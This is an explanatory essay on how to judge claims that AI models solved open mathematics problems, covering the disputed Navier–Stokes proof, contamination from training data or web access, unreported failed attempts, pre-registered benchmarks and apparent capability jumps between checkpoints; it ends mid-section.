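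According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It launched agents on all the open problems, using an internal model still in training. The agents proved versions C and D on September 5. The next day Buckmaster had two calls with people at OpenAI and learned of the proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge hurriedly released their own results late on September 7, and OpenAI released its proof on September 8.

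Buckmaster had put all the project's drafts into Codex. In a statement quoted in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, Buckmaster describes asking OpenAI whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and got no answer. Buckmaster adds, "I do not know whether our data was used."

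OpenAI has said publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. An idea could have reached the proof in several ways, and the evidence on each differs.

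| Possible source | What is known |
|---|---|
| Published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Both teams relied on it |
| News of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress | OpenAI says the rumour prompted its effort |
| Their drafts, read by people or agents during the run | OpenAI denies this |
| Their Codex sessions, through training | OpenAI thinks this unlikely but can't rule it out |

Buckmaster knew of nobody else pursuing the version with a force, and so found it telling that OpenAI had solved it. This is weak evidence of copying, because versions C and D are part of the official problem, OpenAI gave all four versions to its agents, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's paper places its construction in a line of work that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A strong model could have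 found the route in that work.

The differences between the proofs don't settle the matter either. OpenAI says they differ significantly, and its agents also proved a blowup for the Euler equations without any force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to theirs. Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof that the two had found but not released. If he is right, comparing OpenAI's proof only with their published papers would leave out the unreleased proof, which is the most relevant one.

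Buckmaster later pointed out that OpenAI had been training the model since August 28, after the breakthrough. The sessions could therefore have been in the training data, but the dates don't show that they were, since a company can train on data it collected months earlier. Account settings also matter because, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out.

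Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper behind the non-sofic group, raised a similar question after the August announcement. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT, and Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data or been available to the system while it worked on the proof. OpenAI replied with a one-line denial. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom came to regard this answer as too broad after reading OpenAI's more careful wording about Navier–Stokes. Thom had opted out of having chats used for training on June 29, but this did not cover earlier chats. Thom doesn't claim to have evidence that the conversations were used, and has asked OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial.

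The rumour may have helped OpenAI even if no mathematics leaked. Willison (2026), a software developer, compares the situation in a blog post to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. A company that knows a problem has become solvable knows where to spend millions of dollars on computing. That affects what the success shows about the model's ability to choose a promising problem, though it doesn't make the proof easier to find.

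### How much access to solutions changes a score

Researchers call a test contaminated when the model's training data contains the answers. Reading an answer online during the test has a similar effect. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured how much this matters. They collected problems that were open at the start of 2026 and solved by the autumn, wrote each in Lean, and gave 40 of them to seven AI agents.

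Without internet access, the best agent solved 7 of the 40 problems and the worst solved none. Most of the successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. With live internet access, the best result rose to 27, but the agents nearly always fetched the published solution first. All these proofs passed two Lean checkers, so a reader who saw only the Lean files could easily have believed that the agent found all 27 proofs on its own. The agents also tried ten problems that were still open, with no published solution to work from, and solved none.

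Yao and colleagues found that checking dates alone doesn't prevent contamination. In their full set of 110 solved problems, the solution materials for 55 credit an AI system with the key mathematics. If an earlier version of a model produced a proof, its successor may have learned from that work before anyone published it. For each model, they therefore exclude problems that related models solved.

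### A procedure for tracing a result

1. **Search under other names and in other fields.** Describe the theorem without the name of the conjecture, in the vocabulary of each field that might have needed it. Search for more general theorems too, since the result may be a special case that nobody wrote down. Include old papers. An example that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves Erdős Problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. Then search for the key step separately, because looking only for the final sphere-packing bound would not have turned up Miller's argument. Models are good at this work, and it helps to ask one to find the published solution instead of asking whether the problem is open. A search can't prove that no solution exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum user known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that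 AI had supposedly solved, found none this time. The paper accordingly claims only that no earlier solution was known when it was written.

2. **Ask when someone last made a serious attempt.** The age of a problem is a poor guide. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had remained open through obscurity rather than difficulty. Ask a specialist who worked on the problem most recently, what they achieved, and which step was missing. For the non-sofic group, this would have led to the papers from 2016 and 2019. For Navier–Stokes, it would have led to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and to the smoothness of the force as the remaining obstacle.

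3. **Inspect what the model read during the run.** Ask for the search queries, the pages it opened, the files it received and the full prompts, including any hints that people added later. Compare the time when the model opened a paper with the time when the paper's idea first appears in its work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so on that scale someone would have to search the logs by program for authors' names, titles and distinctive terms. Clean logs rule out copying during the run but not memory from training.

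4. **Compare the training cutoff with publication dates.** The cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains nothing new. Use the earliest date on which the idea was available, which may be that of a preprint, a talk or a forum post. If even that is later than the cutoff, the model can't have learned the idea from that source, though it may have learned the earlier work behind it. Find out the cutoff of the exact checkpoint, and whether the developer also trains on users' conversations. Documents such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describe the types and quantities of data, which is too general to show whether a particular draft was included.

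5. **Test the model on problems posed after that date.** Ask a specialist for new questions that need the same kind of idea, preferably ones whose answers the specialist knows but has not published. Turn off internet access and use the same checkpoint. A model that merely remembered a proof should struggle when a changed condition breaks one of its steps. Changing only the names or numbers is a weaker test. One failure doesn't show that the original proof was copied, since the new problem may simply be harder.

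Benchmarks can include some of these precautions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that none of the benchmark's 68 problems had a known solution in August 2026, and that models work with an offline collection of papers. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before a newer model's cutoff and compare all the models on the rest. This guards against a model having learned a known solution, though the model can still reuse old methods, as mathematicians do.

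### Whether recombining known methods is discovery

Most of the disputed results combine known methods in a way that nobody had published. Barreto, who helped solve Problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human work and seems inspired by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. His remark is compatible with KoishiChan's search, because the theorem was apparently new even though the method was largely old.

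Some mathematicians think results like this show patience more than insight. Bloom expects AI to solve more conjectures that need only existing theory, "plus a lot of patience and belief", but suspects that these are a small proportion of open problems. If that is right, success on the cycle double cover conjecture is weak evidence that a model could solve a problem that needs a new theory, and progress should slow as the problems that existing methods can solve run out.

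The opposing view is that much of mathematics has always consisted of combining known methods, so a model that does this well is doing research. Thom described the non-sofic argument as "creative and at the same time elementary", even though one of its ingredients came from Thom's own paper. Graph theorists had the three-bit labels for more than 40 years without getting from four covers to two. The model took less than an hour with 64 subagents. That is probably too little for blind trial and error, so the model must have been able to pick out promising variations. On this view, the same ability should carry over to much of what mathematicians publish.

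The second view seems closer to right about credit, since a proof that specialists missed for decades is a discovery by any ordinary standard. But Bloom's caution about prediction still applies, because success at combining methods is not evidence of success at inventing them. One sign that a method is new is that people use it on other problems. The unit distance disproof may already meet this test, since Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove, for real numbers, another of Erdős's conjectures, about how quickly sums and products must grow.

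A report can avoid much of the argument by naming the new step. For example, "GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture by adding a choice of shifts to edge labels known since 1979" credits the model with the theorem but not with Jaeger's labels.

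## Judging capability from solved problems

A correct new theorem shows that a model can solve one problem, given the prompts, tools and computing power it had. Epoch AI calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to mathematics. The theorem doesn't show how often the model would solve other problems or whether an older model would have done just as well, which is what most people who ask about a model want to know.

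### How many attempts lie behind a success

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem, and a company tries it once on each of 200 problems. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the company would probably have a theorem to announce even though the model fails 99 times out of 100.

| Chance of success on each problem | Chance of at least one success in 200 | Average number of successes |
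|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 87% | 2 |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 20 |

If a company announces only its best result, outsiders can't tell a model with a 1% chance of success from one with a 10% chance. They need to know how many problems the model tried and how many attempts it made, including failures.

Terence Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*). He also objected that developers often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts, that mathematicians may have guided the model, and that parts of a solution may already be in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems.

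OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 show why it matters how many problems a model attempted. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said that it had also tried other major problems without success, according to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI priced the computing behind the solutions at about $2,000. Zvi treats this as the total for all ten, while Willison (2026) takes it as the limit for each and notes that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without a solution. If the total was $2,000 and the model had also failed on 90 problems at the same cost per problem, the cost per solution would be $2,000 with the failures included, instead of $200.

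The number of successes can also be unclear. Google DeepMind's 9 successes out of 353 on Erdős problems (2.5%) were Lean statements, and some problems had more than one. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements came from seven problems, four of which the agent unambiguously resolved. Adamczewski reports that the same team's system resolved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 9%. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the problems.

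### The unit distance disproof and the missing control

OpenAI's internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians confirmed the proof. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which does not specify how many problems the model attempted. The mathematician Xiao Ma then got the same result from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, by giving it some hints. Erik Hoel, who read the transcript, writes in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* that Ma told the model a disproof was already known, asked it to generate a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one of them.

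Hoel argues that this undercuts the advance OpenAI seemed to be claiming. To show that the new model is more capable, the company would need a control, such as an older model that fails at the same task under the same conditions. Without one, the success might come from a search through many problems, from something unusually easy about this one, or from better elicitation. (Elicitation means the prompts, tools, retries and computing power that people use to get a result out of a model.)

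Hoel compares the hints to the feather in *Dumbo*, the film about an elephant who wrongly believes he needs a magic feather to fly. If GPT-5.5 Pro needed little more than the news that a disproof existed, the only certain difference between it and the new model is that the new model didn't need that news. Hoel accepts that some older version could never have found the disproof, but says nobody knows which one.

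Brown replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier, which would be an advance even if an older model can sometimes manage them. The hints also removed two difficulties. People working on the conjecture before May had to choose between proving and disproving it, and Erdős's authority was a reason to try proving it. They also had to keep going without knowing whether an answer was within reach. Ma's choice of which idea to expand may also have helped, if Ma recognised the one that worked.

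We can roughly estimate how much work such hints save. Someone who doesn't know the answer can run the model twice on each conjecture, telling it once that a proof exists and once that a disproof exists, which doubles the work. If the model then offers five ideas and the user has to pursue them all, the total is ten times the original. A model that doesn't need this extra work is a real improvement, but someone with more resources might have got the same disproof from the older model.

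Hoel therefore seems right that the disproof alone is weak evidence of a new ability. The reproduction is also weak evidence that the two models are equally good, because the number of attempts behind it is unknown too. GPT-5.5 Pro might succeed in half of such conversations or in one out of 200, and either rate could have produced the transcript that Hoel read.

A better comparison came after the August results, when Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. Zvi reports that Fable solved five within 24 hours. The two models found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, so Fable was probably not repeating leaked solutions. The mathematician Elliot Glazer said this fitted a suspicion that Astra was not a step change beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the August results came from a concerted elicitation effort.

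The ten problems were on the list because Astra had already solved them, so Fable's score of five out of ten doesn't show that it is half as good as Astra. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of solving each of 20 problems. The first solves about ten. If the second is then given only those ten, it will solve about five, and so would the first on a second try. Fable's score is therefore compatible with the two models being equally good, but also with Astra being much stronger, if Astra would reliably solve all ten again.

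Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of one of the ten theorems in 2016, tried an older model, GPT-5.5, on the full version about a month before OpenAI's announcement. It made little progress, whereas Fable solved the problem. One informal attempt is a poor control, but it suggests that the gain came with Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, before Astra.

A fair test would give both models the whole original list, including the problems the new one failed to solve, with the same prompt, budget and number of tries. Neither model should have internet access, or training data recent enough to contain the solutions. Zvi thinks OpenAI should at least have given GPT-5.6 Sol a similar budget, and assumes it didn't because the comparison would have made worse marketing.

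### What 372 results from 4,000 problems show

OpenAI's October release did come with a denominator. The company posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, a rate of 9.3%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.093 ± 1.96 × √(0.093 × 0.907 / 4,000) ≈ 0.093 ± 0.009,

or about 8.4% to 10.2%. This range covers only the luck of the draw. If the 4,000 problems were a random sample from a much larger pool, the model's success rate on the whole pool would probably lie within it. But OpenAI chose the problems, and nobody outside the company knows how. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a success.

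| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean certificate, by the count of Leech and colleagues | About 156 | 3.9% |
| A Lean file, by the count of Hindustan Times | 127 | 3.2% |

The differences between these rows are much larger than the confidence interval. The two Lean rows are minimum figures, since a result without a Lean file may well be correct. The two figures may differ because OpenAI was still adding files, as it had promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

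The three withdrawals and 14 revisions hardly affect the rate. The remaining 719 manuscripts still cover 372 groups. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the withdrawals came on October 7, after someone found a sign error in a proof. Zvi notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs. The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the original 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is not an error rate, because few of the manuscripts could have been read carefully within a day, and some of the revisions only clarified conditions.

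The 9.3% could also be too low. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems that the company left out. It might also have solved more with a larger budget. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. By contrast, the Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

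The three-hour average covers only the problems that produced results, so it leaves out the time spent on failures. It also doesn't show differences in effort between results. The theorem that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the other results.

Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. On September 21, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. If the 45% refers to those, the list then had only a little over 220 problems. The rate could have fallen by October without the model becoming worse. A company that starts with its most promising problems will see its rate fall as it works through the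 rest, and OpenAI may also have spent more on each problem in September.

The release had no control either. Zvi quotes a user called Sauers, whose agents had already solved some of the problems with publicly available models, and who wondered what share needed OpenAI's internal model. Outsiders can't rerun the whole test because OpenAI hasn't said which problems its model failed to solve. They can only test other models on the 372 problems it solved, which favours OpenAI's model in the same way as Alpöge's test of Fable.

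OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August. Its independent advisory group had urged AI companies to publish details such as the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The company gave estimates of the computing and the number of problems, but did not name the model and published few of the prompts. A list of the 4,000 problems with the outcome of each would be more useful than any of these details, because other people could run the missing controls.

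### Tests that choose the problems first

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the problems before any model tries them and reporting every outcome. For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open on his site. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human guidance.

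In the first results, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because if Astra and Sol were equally good and resolved two conjectures between them, Astra would have resolved both about a quarter of the time.

Repeated attempts are more convincing. Epoch AI ran Astra eight more times on the two conjectures it had solved, and Astra succeeded every time for less than $300. The other four models had one attempt at each conjecture, eight in all, and failed every time. If all 16 attempts had the same chance of success, the eight successes would all be Astra's about once in 13,000 cases. Some of Astra's repeats used different agent settings, but this is still good evidence that Astra could do something the others couldn't.

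The repeated attempts also show that a 3% score is better read as the share of such problems the model can solve at that budget than as a 3% chance on every problem. On the conjectures for which Epoch AI reports repeated attempts, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, and ten of those successes were on the same two conjectures. It failed all 172 attempts on 56 others. When run again, the model occasionally solves a problem it had failed, but most of the problems remained unsolved.

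The budget also affects the score. Erdős Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. With n numbers, repeated doubling gives a largest member of $2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on this by more than a constant factor, and Astra disproved the conjecture during the benchmark run at a cost of $405. The attempt exceeded the intended limit because Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices and used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Epoch AI therefore didn't count the result. A $450 limit would have given Astra at least three successes, or 4.4%.

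The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each resolved conjecture. Counting the extra attempts, Astra's five resolved conjectures cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each, partly because Epoch AI kept repeating problems Astra had already solved. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while writing it in Lean. A proof may need standard results that Mathlib lacks, and the model has to formalize those first.

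By October 29, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's page on *FrontierMath Erdős*. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. That 25% counts every solver at any cost, so it isn't any one model's score, but it does show that many more of the problems were solvable than the first benchmark run suggested. Before the benchmark, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

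OEIS Open uses the same approach on easier problems. Its 492 conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. OEIS Open Lite is a random subset of 100 conjectures, which allows a larger budget for each one.

| Test | Model | Limit per conjecture | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $50 | 22% |
| OEIS Open | GPT-5.5 | $50 | 26% |
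| OEIS Open | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% |
| OEIS Open Lite | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Claude Fable 5 | $300 | 0% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra | $300 | 3% |

Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a set of open conjectures from the OEIS but none of a second set, even with a larger budget. It is therefore true that the model can solve open problems, but that description is not very informative. The OEIS conjectures are more obscure than those in the second set. The encyclopedia lists no links or references for the sequences in 47% of them, and Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37%.

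Adamczewski also tested how much elicitation mattered. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference to the scores, and neither did a more elaborate agent that could delegate work and keep notes. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points. The simple agent resolved more than three times as many conjectures as Google DeepMind's much more complex system, at a similar cost per success, although it used slightly newer models. These results come from one kind of problem, and prompts may matter more on harder ones.

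Adamczewski found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol led the previous generation by only a few points on OEIS Open Lite, and concluded that they were not a qualitative jump. FrontierMath Erdős could not have shown a difference between these models, because every model before Astra scored zero. A test can't distinguish two models if both solve all of its problems or both solve none.

Jenne and colleagues' random sample of 200 conjectures is closer to what working mathematicians pose. They took only one conjecture from each paper so that a paper with many conjectures would not dominate the sample. The 125 proposed solutions came from three rounds of attempts, and no experts checked them.

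| Attempt | Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 | 22% |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 | 18% |

In the last column, stronger models have lower rates. The strongest model has the lowest rate because it received only the conjectures that the others had not resolved. It also had their notes, and 7 of its 11 proofs built on them.

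The solutions varied greatly in how much capability they showed. A model reviewer classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two attempts, including a loop of five vertices, as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Five of the six counterexamples from the third attempt involved a less obvious choice. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that later preprints had settled, although three of those nine gave an independent argument. The median cost was $1.71 or less at each stage, so a researcher has good reason to try a model on a new conjecture before publishing it. But many of these conjectures had probably never been seriously attempted, and the 125 proposed solutions provide little evidence of how models would do on problems that specialists have worked on for years.

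### From mathematics to other work

Mathematical results would matter more if they predicted what a model can do in other fields. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues that they do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) He reasons that a proof requires long, consistent reasoning and one mistake can invalidate it, so a model that writes good proofs has to find and fix its own errors. He also says that OpenAI's training methods are general, and he expects progress in other sciences to follow.

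Mathematics may also be a special case. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes, while other fields are messier. It also gives an example of uneven ability from 2023, when OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, but AI tools still couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". Hoel makes a similar point about writing, where models have produced passable prose for about five years without overtaking good human writers.

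METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers more systematic evidence in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries, mostly up to early August 2026, and found the sharpest in software security. People reported 6 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025 and 39 by August 5, 2026, of which METR attributes at least 18 to AI. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but less measurably. METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which includes making algorithms faster. AI had made five contributions to a contest for training a small language model quickly, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

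The security figures support Bubeck, since finding a flaw in a program also takes careful logical reasoning. The optimisation figures are harder to explain. Anyone can check whether a program runs faster, so easy checking can't fully explain why AI does well in mathematics. Some of these figures are already out of date. METR listed the matrix multiplication exponent among the series with no acceleration, but OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4 in October.

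METR's data also include discoveries made without AI, and the pace of discovery depends on more than ability. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on other searches, and that AI companies may keep faster algorithms secret. If so, models could be equally capable in two fields and still produce very different public records of discoveries.

Success at proving theorems may not even carry over to the rest of mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*, writes that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas "is often much more difficult than proving them". All three tests give the model a finished statement, so they don't measure this skill. A company choosing a model for chemistry or law would learn more from testing it on a fixed set of tasks in that field, and counting the failures, than from another proof of a famous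 theorem.

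## Measuring a capability jump during training

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, produced by a model it had been training since August 28. OpenAI said a "step change" in the model's performance was one reason it tried the problem. It published the proof and a Lean file, so anyone can check the theorem, but it published no scores that would let outsiders check the step change.

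A capability jump is a gain between checkpoints or models that is larger than the earlier trend predicts. Showing a jump requires scores from before and after the gain, measured on the same problems under the same conditions. It also requires enough older scores to establish the trend.

### The Navier–Stokes run

| Date in 2026 | What happened, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| August 28 | Training of the new model begins |
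| September 1 | OpenAI launches agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others |
| During the run | Nearly 100 agents solve a related problem, about the Euler equations without an outside force, in roughly 50 hours |
| After that | OpenAI moves agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and shows them the Euler result |
| September 5 | A group of about 10,000 agents finishes the proof, some 88 hours after the first launch |
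| September 6 | GPT-6 Astra finishes writing and checking the proof in Lean, which took another 17 hours |

Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives August 28 as the day OpenAI deployed the agents. That date can't be right if the run took 88 hours and ended on September 5.

OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model that became available during the run. The company didn't say when it switched, so outsiders can't tell whether the earlier version had already found the main idea or had stopped making progress. OpenAI also changed the prompts. It used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents, then passed them to the other groups, including the one that found the proof.

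The amount of computing also grew. The Euler result used about 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours). Navier–Stokes used far more, though less than the 880,000 agent-hours that 10,000 agents would have used over the full 88 hours, because many agents joined later. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) while solving Navier–Stokes. An older model might also have done surprisingly well with that much computing.

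The model's starting ability is also unknown, because OpenAI didn't say what it could do on August 28. The agents were launched four days after training started. The model may have learned a great deal in that time, but developers often start a training run from an existing model, so it may have been nearly as good at the start.

The Euler problem would make a cheaper test than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could give it to GPT-6 Astra and to the new model's saved checkpoints. Each run would use 100 agents for 50 hours, with the same prompts and a copy of the internet from before September. Several runs of each would show whether the new model was better and roughly when it improved. The proof is correct whichever checkpoint found it.

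### First Proof and the effect of retries

OpenAI had described progress during training once before. In February 2026 it tried the ten First Proof questions on a model it was training to reason more rigorously. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) quotes the researcher James R. Lee, who found it incredible to watch a model "get tangibly smarter day by day". Lee says the model could already solve problems 9 and 10 when the test began. As training continued, the model solved at least three more by OpenAI's estimate, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

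This comparison is better evidence than the Navier–Stokes run because the problems stayed the same while the model changed. But the later versions had advantages the first lacked. OpenAI sometimes suggested that they retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts, and they sometimes asked the model to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

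Retries alone could produce a similar record. Suppose the model never improved and had a 15% chance of solving each of the eight remaining problems on any attempt. With three more attempts at each, it would have a 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, chance of solving each problem, and would solve about three of the eight on average. The model probably did improve, since it was being trained for this kind of work. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts by each version, so readers can't separate the effect of improvement from the effect of retries.

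The grading was uncertain as well. OpenAI first thought the model's answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but later decided it was wrong. With only ten problems, one grading mistake changes the score by ten percentage points.

### How steady progress can look sudden

A long proof fails if any essential step fails. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and it never goes back to fix a mistake. If that probability is 95%, the whole proof is correct with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it is 99%, the probability for the whole proof is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

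| Each step correct | Average number of wrong steps in 100 | 20-step proof correct | 100-step proof correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 96% | 4 | 44% | 1.7% |
| 97% | 3 | 54% | 4.8% |
| 98% | 2 | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 82% | 37% |

If each row is a checkpoint, the number of wrong steps falls by the same amount each time, but the number of complete 100-step proofs stays near zero for three checkpoints and then jumps. On 68 such problems, the first checkpoint would probably solve none and the last about 25.

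In real proofs, unlike in this simplified model, some steps are much harder than others, and good AI models look for their own mistakes. An AI model that gets 5% of its steps wrong but fixes four out of five of those errors also ends up with 99% of its steps correct. Learning to check its work could therefore produce the whole jump, even if its first drafts had as many errors as before.

Researchers debated this effect in 2022 and 2023 as it related to model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did much better.

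Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created many of these jumps. Most of the tests gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they counted the wrong digits instead, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger tests also showed that the small models got a few sums right rather than none. They also made sudden "abilities" appear in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

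Wei and colleagues had already warned in their paper that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains. The two sides were partly answering different questions. The smooth score is more useful for forecasting because it gives advance warning. The all-or-nothing score measures what matters to someone who needs a correct sum or a complete proof, and a rise from 0.6% to 37% is a large practical change even if nothing sudden happened inside the model.

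### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

Some jumps are abrupt no matter how they are scored. Models get much of their mathematical skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and learns from the difference between the good and bad ones, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

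If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. When the chance reaches 5%, 56% of groups do. Useful groups are then 35 times as common, so a model can make almost no progress for a long time and then improve quickly.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained models on families of programming problems that the original models failed even with many attempts. The reward stayed near zero for a long stretch, then climbed abruptly until the models solved almost all the problems. Reaching that level required extra techniques, such as giving partial credit early in training.

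Other gains from reinforcement learning are mostly in reliability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts.

For example, suppose one checkpoint solves a problem on 2% of its attempts and a later one on 50%. On a single attempt, the later checkpoint is 25 times as likely to succeed. With 64 attempts, the earlier one succeeds at least once 73% of the time, and the later one almost always does. The later checkpoint saves a lot of money because it needs fewer attempts, but the earlier one could already find the proof.

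Reasoning models, which developers train in this way to work through a problem before answering, also seem to have sped up progress from one model to the next. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the history of four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including an index built from mathematics benchmarks, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. This acceleration is in the trend across many models, so it doesn't show that capability jumped during any single training run.

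### A protocol for comparing checkpoints

Developers usually keep their checkpoints, so they can run a fair test even after someone notices a jump. The test should go roughly like this:

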